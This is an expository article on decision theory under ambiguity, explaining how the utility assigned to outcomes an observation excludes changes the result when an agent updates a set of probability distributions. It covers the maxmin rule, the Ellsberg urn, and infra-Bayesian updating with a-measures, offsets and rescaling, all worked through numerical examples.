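# Choosing a utility for excluded outcomes when updating a set of probability distributions

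## Why the value of outcomes that did not happen affects an update

Updating means revising beliefs after an observation. In ordinary probability theory, an agent updates by removing the outcomes that the observation rules out and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The utilities of the removed outcomes do not affect the result. But an agent that holds a set of probability distributions, and judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the set, must assign a utility to the outcomes that did not happen before it can rank its remaining options. The utility it chooses can change which option ranks highest.

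The question arose in economics, in the study of ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1991; journal version 1993), Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed and axiomatized several update rules for agents with no unique probability distribution. The question came up again in 2020, when Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing infra-Bayesianism. nLab, an online mathematics encyclopedia, describes infra-Bayesianism as a theory of reinforcement learning (learning to act from rewards) for cases where the true distribution may not be among the learner's hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel made the utility of the excluded outcomes an explicit input to the update that the agent must supply.

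### Sets of distributions and the worst-case rule

The standard illustration is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses a version with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. A bet pays 1 or 0 depending on the colour of a ball drawn from the urn. People typically prefer a bet on black to a bet on red. But if both bets also pay 1 on yellow, they typically prefer the bet on red or yellow to the bet on black or yellow.

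No single distribution fits both preferences. The first requires black to be more probable than red, and the second requires the reverse, because yellow adds the same amount to both sides of the second comparison.

A set of distributions does fit them. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (Caprio, Chen and colleagues, 2026 revision) defines such a set, commonly called a credal set, as a nonempty, closed and convex collection of probability measures. "Convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. The agent considers each member possible but assigns no weights to them.

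To choose, the agent needs a rule that works without weights. The worst-case rule, which economists call maxmin expected utility, computes the expected utility of an option under every distribution in the set C, keeps the lowest figure, and picks the option whose lowest figure is highest:

value of f = min over p in C of E_p[f]

Here f is an option, written as the utility it yields in each outcome. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) credits Abraham Wald (1950) with using the rule and Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) with its axioms.

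For the urn, Hanany and Klibanoff take the set of distributions in which black has probability 1/3, red has between 1/4 and 5/12, and yellow has the rest. A bet on black is then worth 1/3, and a bet on red is worth 1/4, its lowest expectation. If yellow also pays 1, the bet on red-or-yellow is worth 2/3 under every distribution in the set, while the bet on black-or-yellow is worth only 7/12, its expectation when yellow has probability 1/4. The worst-case rule therefore reproduces both typical preferences. It compares the bets' lowest expectations. If it compared their worst outcomes instead, it would rank all four bets equally, because each can pay 0.

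### With one distribution the outside value cancels

When the agent learns that an event E has happened, the outcomes outside E are excluded, and the options still open differ only in what they yield inside E. But to apply the worst-case rule unchanged, the agent needs a utility for every outcome, including those outside E. The utility it assigns to outcomes outside E is the outside value, written g, or k when it is a single constant.

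With just one distribution p, the filled-in option has the expected utility

p(E) × (conditional value of f) + (what g contributes outside E)

The first factor, p(E), is the likelihood, which is the probability that p gave to E beforehand. The conditional value is the expected utility of f under p, given E, as calculated by Bayes' rule. The last term does not depend on f, so it cancels when the agent compares two options. The options' total values then differ by p(E) times the difference between their conditional values, so the ranking is the same as under ordinary conditioning, whatever g is.

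Leonard Savage built his 1954 theory of choice on the sure-thing principle. Pires describes how this principle yields a definition of preference after an agent observes an event E. The definition gives two options the same payoffs h outside E, and the one the agent prefers before the observation is the one it prefers afterwards. Under the sure-thing principle, this preference is the same for every h. An agent that satisfies the principle can therefore assign any payoffs to the excluded outcomes, or ignore those outcomes altogether.

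### With a set it does not

In the urn, let E be the event that the ball is not yellow, and let k be the utility the agent assigns to yellow. An expectation changes linearly across the set, so its minimum is at one of the two extreme distributions, and we need to check only those two.

| | Red 1/4, yellow 5/12 | Red 5/12, yellow 1/4 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 1/3 + 5k/12 | 1/3 + k/4 | 1/3 + k/4 |
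| Bet on red | 1/4 + 5k/12 | 5/12 + k/4 | 1/4 + 5k/12 |

In each of the first two columns, the outside value k cancels, as it should. Black is ahead by 1/12 for every k if red has probability 1/4, and red is ahead by 1/12 for every k if red has probability 5/12. In the last column k doesn't cancel, because the two bets have different worst cases. The worst case for the bet on black is the distribution with less yellow, where the excluded outcomes add only k/4. The worst case for the bet on red is the distribution with more yellow, where they add 5k/12. Black is therefore better at k = 0, by 1/3 to 1/4, the two bets tie at k = 1/2, and red is better at k = 1, by 2/3 to 7/12.

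The choice of k affects the comparison between options because the agent takes a minimum over its set of distributions. If it took a weighted average instead, it would in effect hold one distribution, the weighted mixture, and k would again add the same amount to each option. The worst-case rule evaluates each option with the distribution in the set that gives that option its lowest expected utility. Two options can therefore be evaluated with distributions that assign different probabilities to the excluded outcomes, and so give different weights to k.

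Pires points out that without the sure-thing principle, the preference that Savage's method gives after learning E depends on which h one fills in outside E. Gilboa and Schmeidler accepted this dependence and defined a family of rules, one for each h. Each rule compares options by giving them all the same h outside E. They argued for the rule that assigns the best possible prize to the excluded outcomes.

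### An identity for a constant outside value

When the outside value is a constant k, a little algebra separates its two effects. Under a distribution p, the filled-in option f is worth

p(E) × (conditional value of f under p) + (1 − p(E)) × k

Collecting the terms in p(E) turns this into k + p(E) × (conditional value − k). The leading k is the same for every p, so it can move outside the minimum:

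value of f = k + min over p in C of p(E) × (conditional value of f under p − k)

The calculation starts from k, the utility assigned to outcomes outside E. For each distribution, the value moves from k towards the conditional value given E, by a fraction of the gap equal to the probability of E under that distribution. The worst-case rule uses the lowest of the resulting values.

The lower the likelihood a distribution gave E, the smaller its move from k. If the conditional values lie above k, every move is upward and the least favourable is the smallest, so distributions that made E unlikely tend to determine the option's value. If the conditional values lie below k, every move is downward and the least favourable is the largest, so distributions that made E likely tend to determine it. Suppose an option has the conditional value 0.6 under every member of a set, and the members' likelihoods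 run from 0.2 to 0.9. With k = 0.5, the member with the lowest likelihood determines the option's value, which is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.52. With the same evidence but k = 0.7, the member with the highest likelihood determines it, and the value is 0.7 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.61.

This is only a tendency, because the conditional value usually varies along with the likelihood, and the distribution that governs is the one with the smallest product of the likelihood and the conditional value minus k. For example, the bet on black has a conditional value of 4/7 under the distribution that gave "not yellow" a likelihood of 7/12, and 4/9 under the one that gave it 3/4. At k = 0.2, both conditional values are above k, yet the second distribution governs despite its higher likelihood, because its lower conditional value makes the product smaller. Its product is 3/4 × (4/9 − 0.2), or about 0.18, while the first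 distribution's is 7/12 × (4/7 − 0.2), or about 0.22. If some distributions put an option's conditional value above k and others put it below, one of those that put it below must govern, because only they make the product negative.

The identity also shows that each unit added to k adds 1 − p(E) to an option's value, as long as the same distribution p remains the option's worst case. A higher k therefore favours options whose worst-case distribution gives E a low prior probability. In the urn example, it favours the bet on red, whose value rises by 5/12 per unit of k, compared with 1/4 for the bet on black.

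Options have no conditional value under a distribution that gave E probability zero, but every filled-in option has a value of exactly k under it. As long as that distribution stays in the set, no option can be worth more than k. Two options with values above k under every other distribution in the set would then tie, however different they were. Hanany and Klibanoff avoid this case by updating only on events to which every distribution in the set gives positive probability.

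None of this determines which k to use. The outside value can also vary from one excluded outcome to another. Its contribution then depends on how each distribution spreads its probability outside E, so the formula above would need to be modified.

### Dynamic consistency and consequentialism

Two requirements on updated preferences recur throughout the literature, and most arguments for a particular outside value appeal to one or the other.

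An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it judged best before an observation is the one it still judges best afterwards. In Hanany and Klibanoff's version, the plan has to remain at least as good as every feasible alternative that would have had the same payoffs in the excluded outcomes.

Consequentialism, in a narrower sense than in moral philosophy, requires that choice after an observation depend only on what can still happen. *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2018) expresses this as the condition that a payoff's conditional expectation depend only on the payoff's values inside the observed event.

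An agent with a single distribution never has to choose between ignoring the payoffs outside E and preserving the best plan, because Bayes' rule does both. Hanany and Klibanoff add the converse, that if such an agent updates by adopting a conditional distribution for each event, dynamic consistency requires the one given by Bayes' rule.

In Hanany and Klibanoff's urn example, the agent hears whether the ball is yellow before it picks a colour. Yellow pays 0 in one problem and 1 in the other, whatever the agent does. Before the draw, its best plan is "black, if the ball is not yellow" in the first problem and "red, if the ball is not yellow" in the second. Once it hears that the ball is not yellow, the two problems are identical, because the same two colours remain possible with the same payoffs. A consequentialist agent with a strict preference must therefore bet on the same colour in both,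 which means abandoning its plan in one of them. An agent that keeps both plans has to let its choice depend on what yellow would have paid.

An agent that uses the same constant k in both problems behaves as a consequentialist, whatever the value of k. It bets on black both times if k is below 1/2 and on red both times if k is above 1/2.

Pires keeps consequentialism and defends full Bayesian updating, which applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set. Hanany and Klibanoff instead keep dynamic consistency and let the update depend on the plan and on the options that were available. Caprio and colleagues survey the wider field of imprecise probability and conclude that no single operation should be called "the" update.

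### The running example

The following example is smaller than the urn and easier to reuse for each rule. Utilities range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The agent's set contains two distributions, A and B, and all their mixtures. The agent has just observed E, which had probability 0.5 under A and 0.01 under B. It must now choose between options f1 and f2.

| | Likelihood of E | Conditional value of f1 | Conditional value of f2 |
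|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Distribution B | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Which option is better depends on the distribution. Under A alone, f2 has the higher expected utility before the observation, by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.25. Under B alone, f1 has the higher expected utility, by 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.005. The outside value affects neither difference because it cancels, as shown above.

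An agent willing to weight A and B would find the choice easy. The observation was fifty times as probable under A as under B, and f2 comes out ahead as soon as A had a prior weight of more than about 2 per cent. With equal prior weights, the conditional values of the two options are about 0.31 for f1 and 0.79 for f2. The agent with a set has no such weights to combine with the evidence. Its mixtures of A and B do not help it either, since the minimum over the whole set always falls on A or on B. Putting the data into the identity gives

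value of f1 = k + min[0.5 × (0.3 − k), 0.01 × (0.9 − k)]

value of f2 = k + min[0.5 × (0.8 − k), 0.01 × (0.4 − k)]

Everything in these two lines is known except k. Which option should the agent choose?

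## The update step by step

Once the agent has chosen k, the infra-Bayesian update returns a new belief state, which the agent can use for later choices and update again. An agent that expects further observations needs such a state, because the formulas for f1 and f2 settle only a single choice. A set of probability distributions is usually too simple to serve as that state.

### Measures with an offset

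Kosoy and Appel attach a number to each member of the set. The result is an a-measure, a pair (m, b). The first part, m, is a measure: it gives weights to outcomes as a probability distribution does, but the weights need not sum to one. The second part, b, is a number no lower than zero, the offset. The pair values an option f at

m(f) + b

where m(f) is the sum of f's utilities, each multiplied by the weight of its outcome. The offset is utility that the agent receives whatever it does next. In Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, which builds the update into a working program, the offset stands for value that the observation has already settled.

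The worst-case rule stays the same, so an option's value is the lowest m(f) + b in the set. A probability distribution p is the a-measure (p, 0), so the agent's original set is already a set of a-measures.

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures scaled so that the constant payoff 0 has worst-case value 0 and the constant payoff 1 has worst-case value 1. Kosoy and Appel also require the set to be closed and convex, and if it contains (m, b), to contain every pair with the same m and a larger offset. Adding these members doesn't change any worst-case value, because a larger offset cannot lower a minimum and a mixture is never worth less than the worse of its components. The requirement ensures that two sets that agree on the value of every bounded payoff are the same set.

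The agent can ignore nearly all of these members when calculating the update. The first two steps are linear, so they turn a mixture of two a-measures into the same mixture of their updated versions. Aryal and colleagues point out that linear steps create no new corners, so their program stores and updates only the corners of the set. In the running example, the corners are (A, 0) and (B, 0).

### Restrict, add, rescale

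Suppose the agent has observed E and has settled on an outside value g. The update then has three steps.

1. Restrict: cut every measure m down to E, dropping the weight it gave to outcomes outside E.
2. Add: work out what g was worth on the dropped outcomes, using the weights m gave them, and add that amount to the offset.
3. Rescale: subtract from every offset the worst-case value of payoff 0 on E, then divide every measure and every offset by the gap between the worst-case values of payoff 1 and payoff 0 on E.

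The first two steps make up the raw update, which Aryal and colleagues print in the form

(m, b) → (m restricted to E, b + m(g outside E))

with g set equal to the return the agent is evaluating.

The raw update keeps everything relevant to the choice. Before the observation, the a-measure (m, b) assigned the value m(f on E) + m(g outside E) + b to the filled-in option, which has utility f on E and g outside it. After the raw update, the new pair assigns the same value to f, with the term m(g outside E) moved from the measure to the offset.

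Rescaling then changes the units. Write V(f) for the worst-case value, before the observation, of the option that pays f on E and g outside. The complete update gives

updated value of f = (V(f) − V(0)) / (V(1) − V(0))

The same two constants apply to every option, so the agent ranks its options after the update in the same order as the filled-in options before it. The subtraction lowers the offsets as far as possible without making any negative, and the division returns the value of payoff 1 to one.

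Rearranging the formula gives V(f) = V(0) + gap × (updated value of f), so the update preserves dynamic consistency between plans that both yield g outside E. This is guaranteed only if g is what those plans would actually have yielded there. An agent that uses a different g stays consistent with a comparison it made between hypothetical plans, which may not help it compare the plans it actually had.

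### Both constants on the running example

The following table shows all three steps applied to the running example, once with every excluded outcome worth 0 and once with every excluded outcome worth 1. "A given E" is the ordinary conditional distribution from Bayes' rule.

| | g = 0 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A after restricting and adding | (0.5 × A given E, 0) | (0.5 × A given E, 0.5) |
| B after restricting and adding | (0.01 × B given E, 0) | (0.01 × B given E, 0.99) |
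| Worst-case value of payoff 0 on E | 0 | 0.5 |
| Worst-case value of payoff 1 on E | 0.01 | 1 |
| Gap | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| A after rescaling | (50 × A given E, 0) | (1 × A given E, 0) |
| B after rescaling | (1 × B given E, 0) | (0.02 × B given E, 0.98) |

In the column for g = 1, the excluded outcomes have probability 0.5 under distribution A and 0.99 under distribution B, and they add those amounts to the offsets. A payoff of 0 on E is therefore worth 0.5 under A and 0.99 under B, and the lower value is 0.5. A payoff of 1 on E is worth 1 under both, because every outcome is then worth 1. Subtracting 0.5 from the offsets leaves 0 and 0.49, and dividing everything by 0.5, the gap between the lower values for the two payoffs (1 and 0.5), gives the last two rows.

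In the column for g = 0, the offsets stay at zero, so only the division matters. The worst case for a payoff of 1 on E is B, which gave E a probability of 0.01, so the agent divides both measures by 0.01. This brings B's total weight back to 1 and raises A's to 50.

Option f1 ranks first with g = 0 and f2 ranks first with g = 1, although both results start from the same set and the same observation. An outside value between these extremes gives an intermediate result. At k = 0.5, the gap is 0.255, A becomes about (1.96 × A given E, 0), and B becomes about (0.04 × B given E, 0.96).

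In the pair (0.02 × B given E, 0.98), the weight and the offset add up to one. Kosoy and Appel suggest reading such a pair as a gamble. With probability 0.02 the agent gets to make its choice and faces B given E, and with probability 0.98 the choice never arises and the agent gets the best payoff. The pair (50 × A given E, 0) has no similar interpretation, because a weight of fifty is not a probability, but the arithmetic still works.

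### The probability of E relative to g

Kosoy and Appel call the gap V(1) − V(0) the probability of E relative to g. For a single distribution the gap is p(E), but for a set of distributions it also depends on the outside value g. Raising the payoff on E from 0 to 1 raises the expectation under each distribution by that distribution's p(E), so the minimum over the set rises by at least the smallest p(E) and at most the largest. These bounds are the lower and upper probabilities of E, here 0.01 and 0.5, and they hold for any g.

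A constant outside value k fixes the gap exactly. With payoff 1 on E, the filled-in option is worth k + p(E) × (1 − k) under p, which is lowest where p(E) is lowest. With payoff 0 on E it is worth k − p(E) × k, which is lowest where p(E) is highest. Subtracting the second minimum from the first gives

gap = (1 − k) × lower probability + k × upper probability

So the outside value k determines where the gap lies between the lower probability (at k = 0) and the upper probability (at k = 1). In the running example, the gap is 0.01 + 0.49k.

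"Probability" is an awkward name for a quantity that depends on the utilities the agent has assigned to outcomes outside E. Appel reads it as how much is at stake in E, meaning the gap between the best and the worst that the agent could guarantee itself by changing what happens in E, with g fixed everywhere else. In the running example, a difference of 0.5 between two options after the update corresponds to a difference in guaranteed utility beforehand of 0.005 if g = 0 and 0.25 if g = 1. The rescaled values don't show this, because both updates stretch the gap to the same range from 0 to 1. The size of the gap matters once an agent averages over several hypotheses, because each hypothesis then counts in proportion to its own gap.

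### Why Bayes' rule returns for a single distribution

With a single distribution p, the outside value cancels, as before, and the three steps reduce to Bayes' rule. If c is the expected contribution of g outside E, the raw update turns (p, 0) into (p restricted to E, c). The agent then subtracts c from the offset and divides the measure by p(E), which leaves (p given E, 0).

The same is true of an agent that puts weights on several distributions, since it in effect holds a single mixture of them. Aryal and colleagues used this case to check their program. In four simulated problems, its choices and losses exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

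Each member of the set has its own c and p(E), but the agent must subtract the same number and divide by the same number for all of them, so it cannot bring every offset to zero and every measure to a total of one. In the example with g = 1, subtracting 0.5 reduces A's offset to zero but leaves B with an offset of 0.49. After an update, a plain set of distributions is therefore generally no longer a set of distributions, and the belief state must allow for an offset and for measures of different sizes.

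The agent could turn the set back into a set of probability distributions by using a separate subtraction and divisor for each member. This is full Bayesian updating, and it loses the information about how strongly each distribution predicted E. Using a common divisor preserves that information. Distribution A made E fifty times as likely as B did, and A's measure is fifty times as large as B's in both columns of the table (50 to 1 in one, 1 to 0.02 in the other).

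A plain set remains plain after the update when all its members give the observation the same likelihood. In Ellsberg's urn, every distribution gives black a probability of 1/3, so every distribution gives "not black" a likelihood of 2/3. If the agent learns that the ball is not black and uses a constant k, every member acquires the same offset of k/3. The subtraction removes this offset, and dividing by 2/3 turns each measure into a conditional distribution. The result is an ordinary set in which red has a probability between 3/8 and 5/8, whatever the value of k.

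### When rescaling fails

The last step divides by the gap, so it fails when the gap is zero. In that case, payoff 1 on E and payoff 0 on E have the same worst-case value. Every option pays between 0 and 1 on E, so nothing the agent does on E changes its worst case. Kosoy and Appel compare this with a Bayesian agent that tries to condition on an event of probability zero.

How easily the update fails depends on the outside value. With k = 0, the gap is the lower probability of E, so a single distribution that rules out E makes the update fail. With any constant k above zero, the gap also depends on the upper probability, and the update fails only if every distribution in the set rules out E. If g varies across the excluded outcomes, the update fails only if some distribution rules out E and has an expected outside value as low as any other member's.

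Suppose the running example includes a third distribution C that gives E probability 0. The raw update turns C into (0, k), the zero measure with an offset of k.

- If k = 0, the pair is (0, 0), which holds every option down to a value of 0. The gap is zero and the update fails, even though A had given E an even chance.
- If k = 1, the pair is (0, 1), both before and after rescaling. No option is worth more than 1, so C never pulls a value down, and the agent ranks its options as if C were absent.
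- If k = 0.2, the gap is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the division goes through. But C caps every option at k, as explained earlier, so f1 and f2 tie at an updated value of 1, the same as an option that pays the maximum throughout E.

With k = 0.2, the result is a properly scaled infradistribution that gives f1 and f2 the same value. A nonzero gap only ensures that some payoffs on E still affect the value, and these may not include the ones the agent has to choose between.

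### Two updates in a row

Agents usually learn more than one thing. Suppose the agent observes E and updates with outside value g, then observes F and updates with outside value g′. Ignoring rescaling, the first update restricts each measure to E and adds the value of g outside E to its offset. The second restricts the measure to the outcomes in both E and F and adds the value of g′ on the part of E outside F to the offset. A single raw update on "E and F" gives the same result if its outside value is g outside E and g′ on the part of E outside F.

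The rescaling does not change this. The first update subtracts one number from every offset and divides every pair by another number. Both operations are the same for every a-measure, and the second rescaling cancels them.

To check this on the running example, let F have probability 0.2 under A given E and 0.5 under B given E. With g = 1, the agent enters the second update with (1 × A given E, 0) and (0.02 × B given E, 0.98). Restricting to F leaves weights of 0.2 and 0.01, and the newly excluded outcomes raise the offsets to 0.8 and 0.99. The agent subtracts 0.8 from the offsets, then divides the weights and offsets by the new gap of 0.2, which gives weights of 1 and 0.05 and offsets of 0 and 0.95.

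In the single larger update, A and B assign "E and F" probabilities of 0.1 and 0.005, so the raw offsets are 0.9 and 0.995. The agent subtracts 0.9 and divides by 0.1, which gives the same weights and offsets as before. The gaps multiply as conditional probabilities do, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. With g = 0, the result is also the same whether the agent makes one update or two, and A ends with a weight of 20 and B with a weight of 1.

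If the agent uses the same g for both updates, the combined outside value is g everywhere outside "E and F". The order of the evidence therefore does not affect the result, whether g is the constant 0, the constant 1, or any other outside value.

Order can matter if the agent ties different values to different observations. Suppose it assigns 0 to whatever E excludes and 1 to whatever F excludes. An outcome outside both events then gets 0 if the agent learned E first and 1 if it learned F first, because the first update to remove an outcome fixes its value permanently. Order can also matter if the agent picks a new outside value after each observation. Two such agents can start from the same set of distributions, see the same evidence, and still rank their options differently.

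### Graded evidence

Some observations make outcomes less plausible without ruling them out. Kosoy and Appel handle them with a function L, which gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1: the probability that this outcome would have produced the observation. An ordinary event is the special case in which L is 1 inside E and 0 outside. The agent glues its two payoffs together in proportion, so that the filled-in option pays

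L × f + (1 − L) × g

and the raw update becomes

(m, b) → (L × m, b + m((1 − L) × g))

The rescaling does not change. We can justify the formula by labeling every outcome with whether the observation occurred. The observation is then an ordinary event in the larger space of labeled outcomes, and g gives the value of each outcome when the observation did not occur.

Kosoy and Appel also had a technical reason for this extension. On infinite spaces, their original theory assigns values only to continuous payoffs, and filling in an option at the sharp boundary of an event often makes the payoff jump. A continuous L avoids the jump. This problem does not occur with finitely many outcomes.

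Successive graded updates combine as sharp ones do. The likelihood functions multiply, and the combined outside value at each outcome is an average of g and g′, with weights proportional to 1 − L and L × (1 − L′). If g and g′ are the same, the average equals g, and the order of the updates again makes no difference.

In a version of the Ellsberg urn example, the agent hears from a witness that the ball is not yellow, instead of learning it for certain. The witness says "not yellow" with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.2 when it is false. Yellow is therefore still possible, and both bets pay 0 on it. Before the update, the probability of the report was about 0.61 under the distribution that makes yellow most likely and 0.725 under the one that makes it least likely. The probability that the ball is not yellow was about 0.58 under the first and 0.75 under the second, so the distributions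 disagree less about the report than about whether the ball is yellow.

The worst case for each bet falls on the same distribution as before, which gives

value of the bet on black = 0.3 + 0.275k

value of the bet on red = 0.225 + 0.392k

The bet on red overtook the bet on black at k = 1/2 when the news was certain, but with the witness's report it does so only at k = 9/14, or about 0.64. When the distributions disagree less about how likely the observation was, the outside value makes less difference between options with different worst cases, and it has to be higher to reverse the ranking.

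## Discarding the excluded measure

The simplest choice is g = 0, which gives every excluded outcome the worst utility on the scale from 0 to 1. The agent deletes the weight each distribution gave to those outcomes and adds nothing to the offset. Aryal and colleagues contrast the infra-Bayesian update with discarding the value of the branches an observation rules out. At g = 0 this difference disappears, because those branches have no value to carry forward.

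### The formula and the running example

With nothing added outside E, a distribution p values the option f at p(E) × (conditional value of f under p). At g = 0 the rescaling step subtracts nothing and divides by the lower probability of E:

updated value of f = min over p in C of [p(E) / lower probability of E] × (conditional value of f under p)

The ratio in brackets is 1 for the distribution that gave E the lowest likelihood, and it is larger for every distribution that made E more likely. In the running example it is 50 for A and 1 for B, so

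value of f1 = min(50 × 0.3, 1 × 0.9) = min(15, 0.9) = 0.9

value of f2 = min(50 × 0.8, 1 × 0.4) = min(40, 0.4) = 0.4

The agent picks f1. Distribution B governs both options, although it gave the observation a probability of only 0.01.

A has almost no chance of governing. It made E fifty times as likely as the lowest member did, and an updated value cannot exceed 1, so A can govern an option only if it puts that option's conditional value at 1/50 or less. Even if f1 were worth 0.02 under A and f2 were worth 1, the agent would still pick f1, with an updated value of 0.9 against 0.4 for f2. Further evidence for A makes it even less likely to govern. If the agent makes a second, independent observation with the same two likelihoods, the ratio rises to 2,500, and A can govern only options that it values at 0.0004 or less.

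### Why the distribution that fitted worst takes over

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained the problem in his summary of infra-Bayesianism for the Alignment Newsletter, using the same two likelihoods. Intuitively, the observation should count in favour of A. But the worst-case rule uses the smallest value, and scaling each distribution by its likelihood makes B's values the smallest. If the agent instead averaged the two scaled measures with equal weights, A would dominate because its measure is fifty times as large as B's, and f2 would beat f1 by 0.202 to about 0.080.

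Shah attributes the error to ignoring B's expected utility from outcomes outside E. If those outcomes were about as good as the ones inside E, they contributed 99 per cent of B's expected utility before the observation. Deleting them makes B look like a terrible world, when it was only a world in which E rarely happened.

Suppose the excluded outcomes are all worth 0.6. A plan to choose f1 after E is then worth 0.45 under A and 0.603 under B, while a plan to choose f2 is worth 0.7 under A and 0.598 under B. The worst cases are 0.45 for f1 and 0.598 for f2, so f2 is the better plan. Deleting the excluded outcomes subtracts 0.3 from each of A's figures and 0.594 from each of B's, which makes B the worst case for both plans and puts f1 ahead. Shah's summary presents the offset, which keeps the value of the deleted part, as the fix.

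The error can become large after repeated observations. Suppose an agent's set contains two coins and their mixtures. One coin lands heads with probability 0.9 on every toss, and the other lands tails with probability 0.9. The agent sees ten tails in a row and can then bet on the next toss, winning 1 or 0. This run has a probability of 0.1 to the tenth power under the heads-biased coin and is about 3.5 billion times as likely under the tails-biased coin.

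With g = 0, the heads-biased coin determines the value of both bets. A bet on heads is worth 0.9 and a bet on tails is worth 0.1, so the agent bets on heads, as it would after a single tail. Whenever the counts differ, it bets on the side it has seen less often. An agent that gave the two coins equal prior weights would bet on the side it had seen more often, whatever outside value it used.

### Discarding depends on where zero lies

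Deleting the weight on excluded outcomes has the same effect as giving them a utility of 0, because an outcome with no weight contributes 0 to an expectation. An agent who deletes the weight is therefore taking a view on the excluded outcomes, and that view depends on which outcome the agent's scale puts at 0.

Much of statistics and learning theory uses losses, which an agent wants to keep small. We can restate the running example by giving each outcome the loss 1 − f and having the agent minimize its largest expected loss over the set. Without an observation, this is equivalent to the worst-case rule. In the following table, we delete the excluded outcomes on both scales and omit the final division, which does not affect the ranking.

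| | Under A | Under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of f1 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Utility of f2 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Loss of f1 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.35 |
| Loss of f2 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 | 0.1 |

The agent chooses f1 on the utility scale, because f1 has the higher minimum (0.009), but chooses f2 on the loss scale, because f2 has the lower maximum (0.1). The set, the evidence and the preferences over outcomes are the same in both cases. The choices differ because a loss of 0 is the best possible outcome, so deletion on the loss scale amounts to g = 1, the best-outcome rule.

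The offset also depends on whether the scale measures utility or loss. The update with g = 1 turned B into the pair (0.02 × B given E, 0.98), which values an option with conditional value v at 0.02v + 0.98. The corresponding loss is 1 − (0.02v + 0.98) = 0.02 × (1 − v), which is B's ordinary conditional loss multiplied by 0.02, with no offset.

A smaller change of scale has the same effect. Subtracting 0.5 from every utility makes the scale run from −0.5 to 0.5. In expected utility theory the two scales represent the same preferences. But if the agent deletes the excluded outcomes on the new scale, f1 is worth min(−0.1, 0.004) = −0.1 and f2 is worth min(0.15, −0.001) = −0.001, so the agent prefers f2. Deleting outcomes on the new scale is equivalent to setting k = 0.5 on the original scale. Multiplying every utility by a positive factor leaves 0 where it was, so it cannot change the ranking.

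An instruction to discard the excluded measure is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which outcome has value zero. In Kosoy and Appel's original theory, payoffs are utilities between 0 and 1, so zero is the worst outcome. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), a five-part introduction to the theory, uses losses between 0 and 1, so zero is the best outcome, and the agent minimizes the largest expected loss.

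In four of the five parts, Gelb uses ordinary probability distributions, so there is no missing weight for the choice of scale to affect. The fifth part, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, introduces contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their weights may sum to less than one. Gelb collects them into closed, convex sets that also contain every contribution smaller than a member. Adding these smaller contributions cannot raise the maximum loss, because less weight means less loss.

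Gelb interprets the missing weight as the probability of a logical contradiction, and applies this interpretation to problems with a perfect predictor. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only an opaque box or also take a transparent box that holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave the transparent one. Gelb's model has a branch for each prediction, and a branch loses all its weight if the agent acts against that prediction. The loss is 0 for receiving $1 million and 1 for receiving $1,000.

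If the agent takes one box, the branch with the correct prediction gives a loss of 0, and the contradictory branch has no weight and also gives 0, so the maximum loss is 0. If the agent takes both boxes, the branch with the correct prediction gives 1 and the contradictory branch gives 0, so the maximum is 1. The agent therefore takes one box. The contradictory branch never determines the result, because it counts as the best outcome and the agent judges each choice by its worst outcome.

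The same deletion would break the model on a utility scale. A contradictory branch would have a utility of 0, the worst possible, which would reduce the value of both choices to 0 and leave the agent indifferent between $1 million and $1,000. In their original formulation, which used rewards, Kosoy and Appel had to add a separate rule, which they call the Nirvana trick, that gives the agent a very high reward whenever it contradicts a prediction.

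Gelb doesn't cover updating, but Gelb's convention interprets missing weight as a best case, so removing the weight outside E from a set of contributions would treat the excluded outcomes as the best possible. A reader who commented on *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* contrasted this with their own research, which applies a worst-case rule to incomplete measures of the same kind, so the same truncated measure can have opposite meanings under the two conventions.

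### The worst-outcome rule for capacities

Economists reached the case g = 0 in a different way. Some of them represent ambiguity with a capacity, or non-additive probability. A capacity v assigns each event a number from 0 to 1, and an event's number is never larger than that of an event containing it. But the numbers for two events that cannot both happen need not add up to the number for "one or the other". The lower probability of a set of distributions is an example. In Ellsberg's urn, it is 1/4 for red, 1/4 for yellow, and 2/3 for "red or yellow".

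The update rules of Gilboa and Schmeidler, which give every option the same payoff h outside E, apply to capacities as well as to sets. Let h be the worst outcome, with utility 0. A bet that pays 1 on the event A then pays only where both A and E happen, so it is worth v(A and E). A bet that pays 1 throughout E is worth v(E). Rescaling so that the second bet is worth 1 gives

updated v(A) = v(A and E) / v(E)

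This is the usual formula for conditional probability, with a capacity in place of a probability.

The formula also applies to options with many possible payoffs. An agent with a capacity v values such an option f by the Choquet integral, which adds up v(f is at least t) over all levels t from 0 to 1. If f is 0 outside E, then for every t above 0 the event "f is at least t" lies inside E, so dividing its capacity by v(E) gives its updated capacity. The agent can therefore rank all the options with the updated capacity and needs no separate record of what E excluded.

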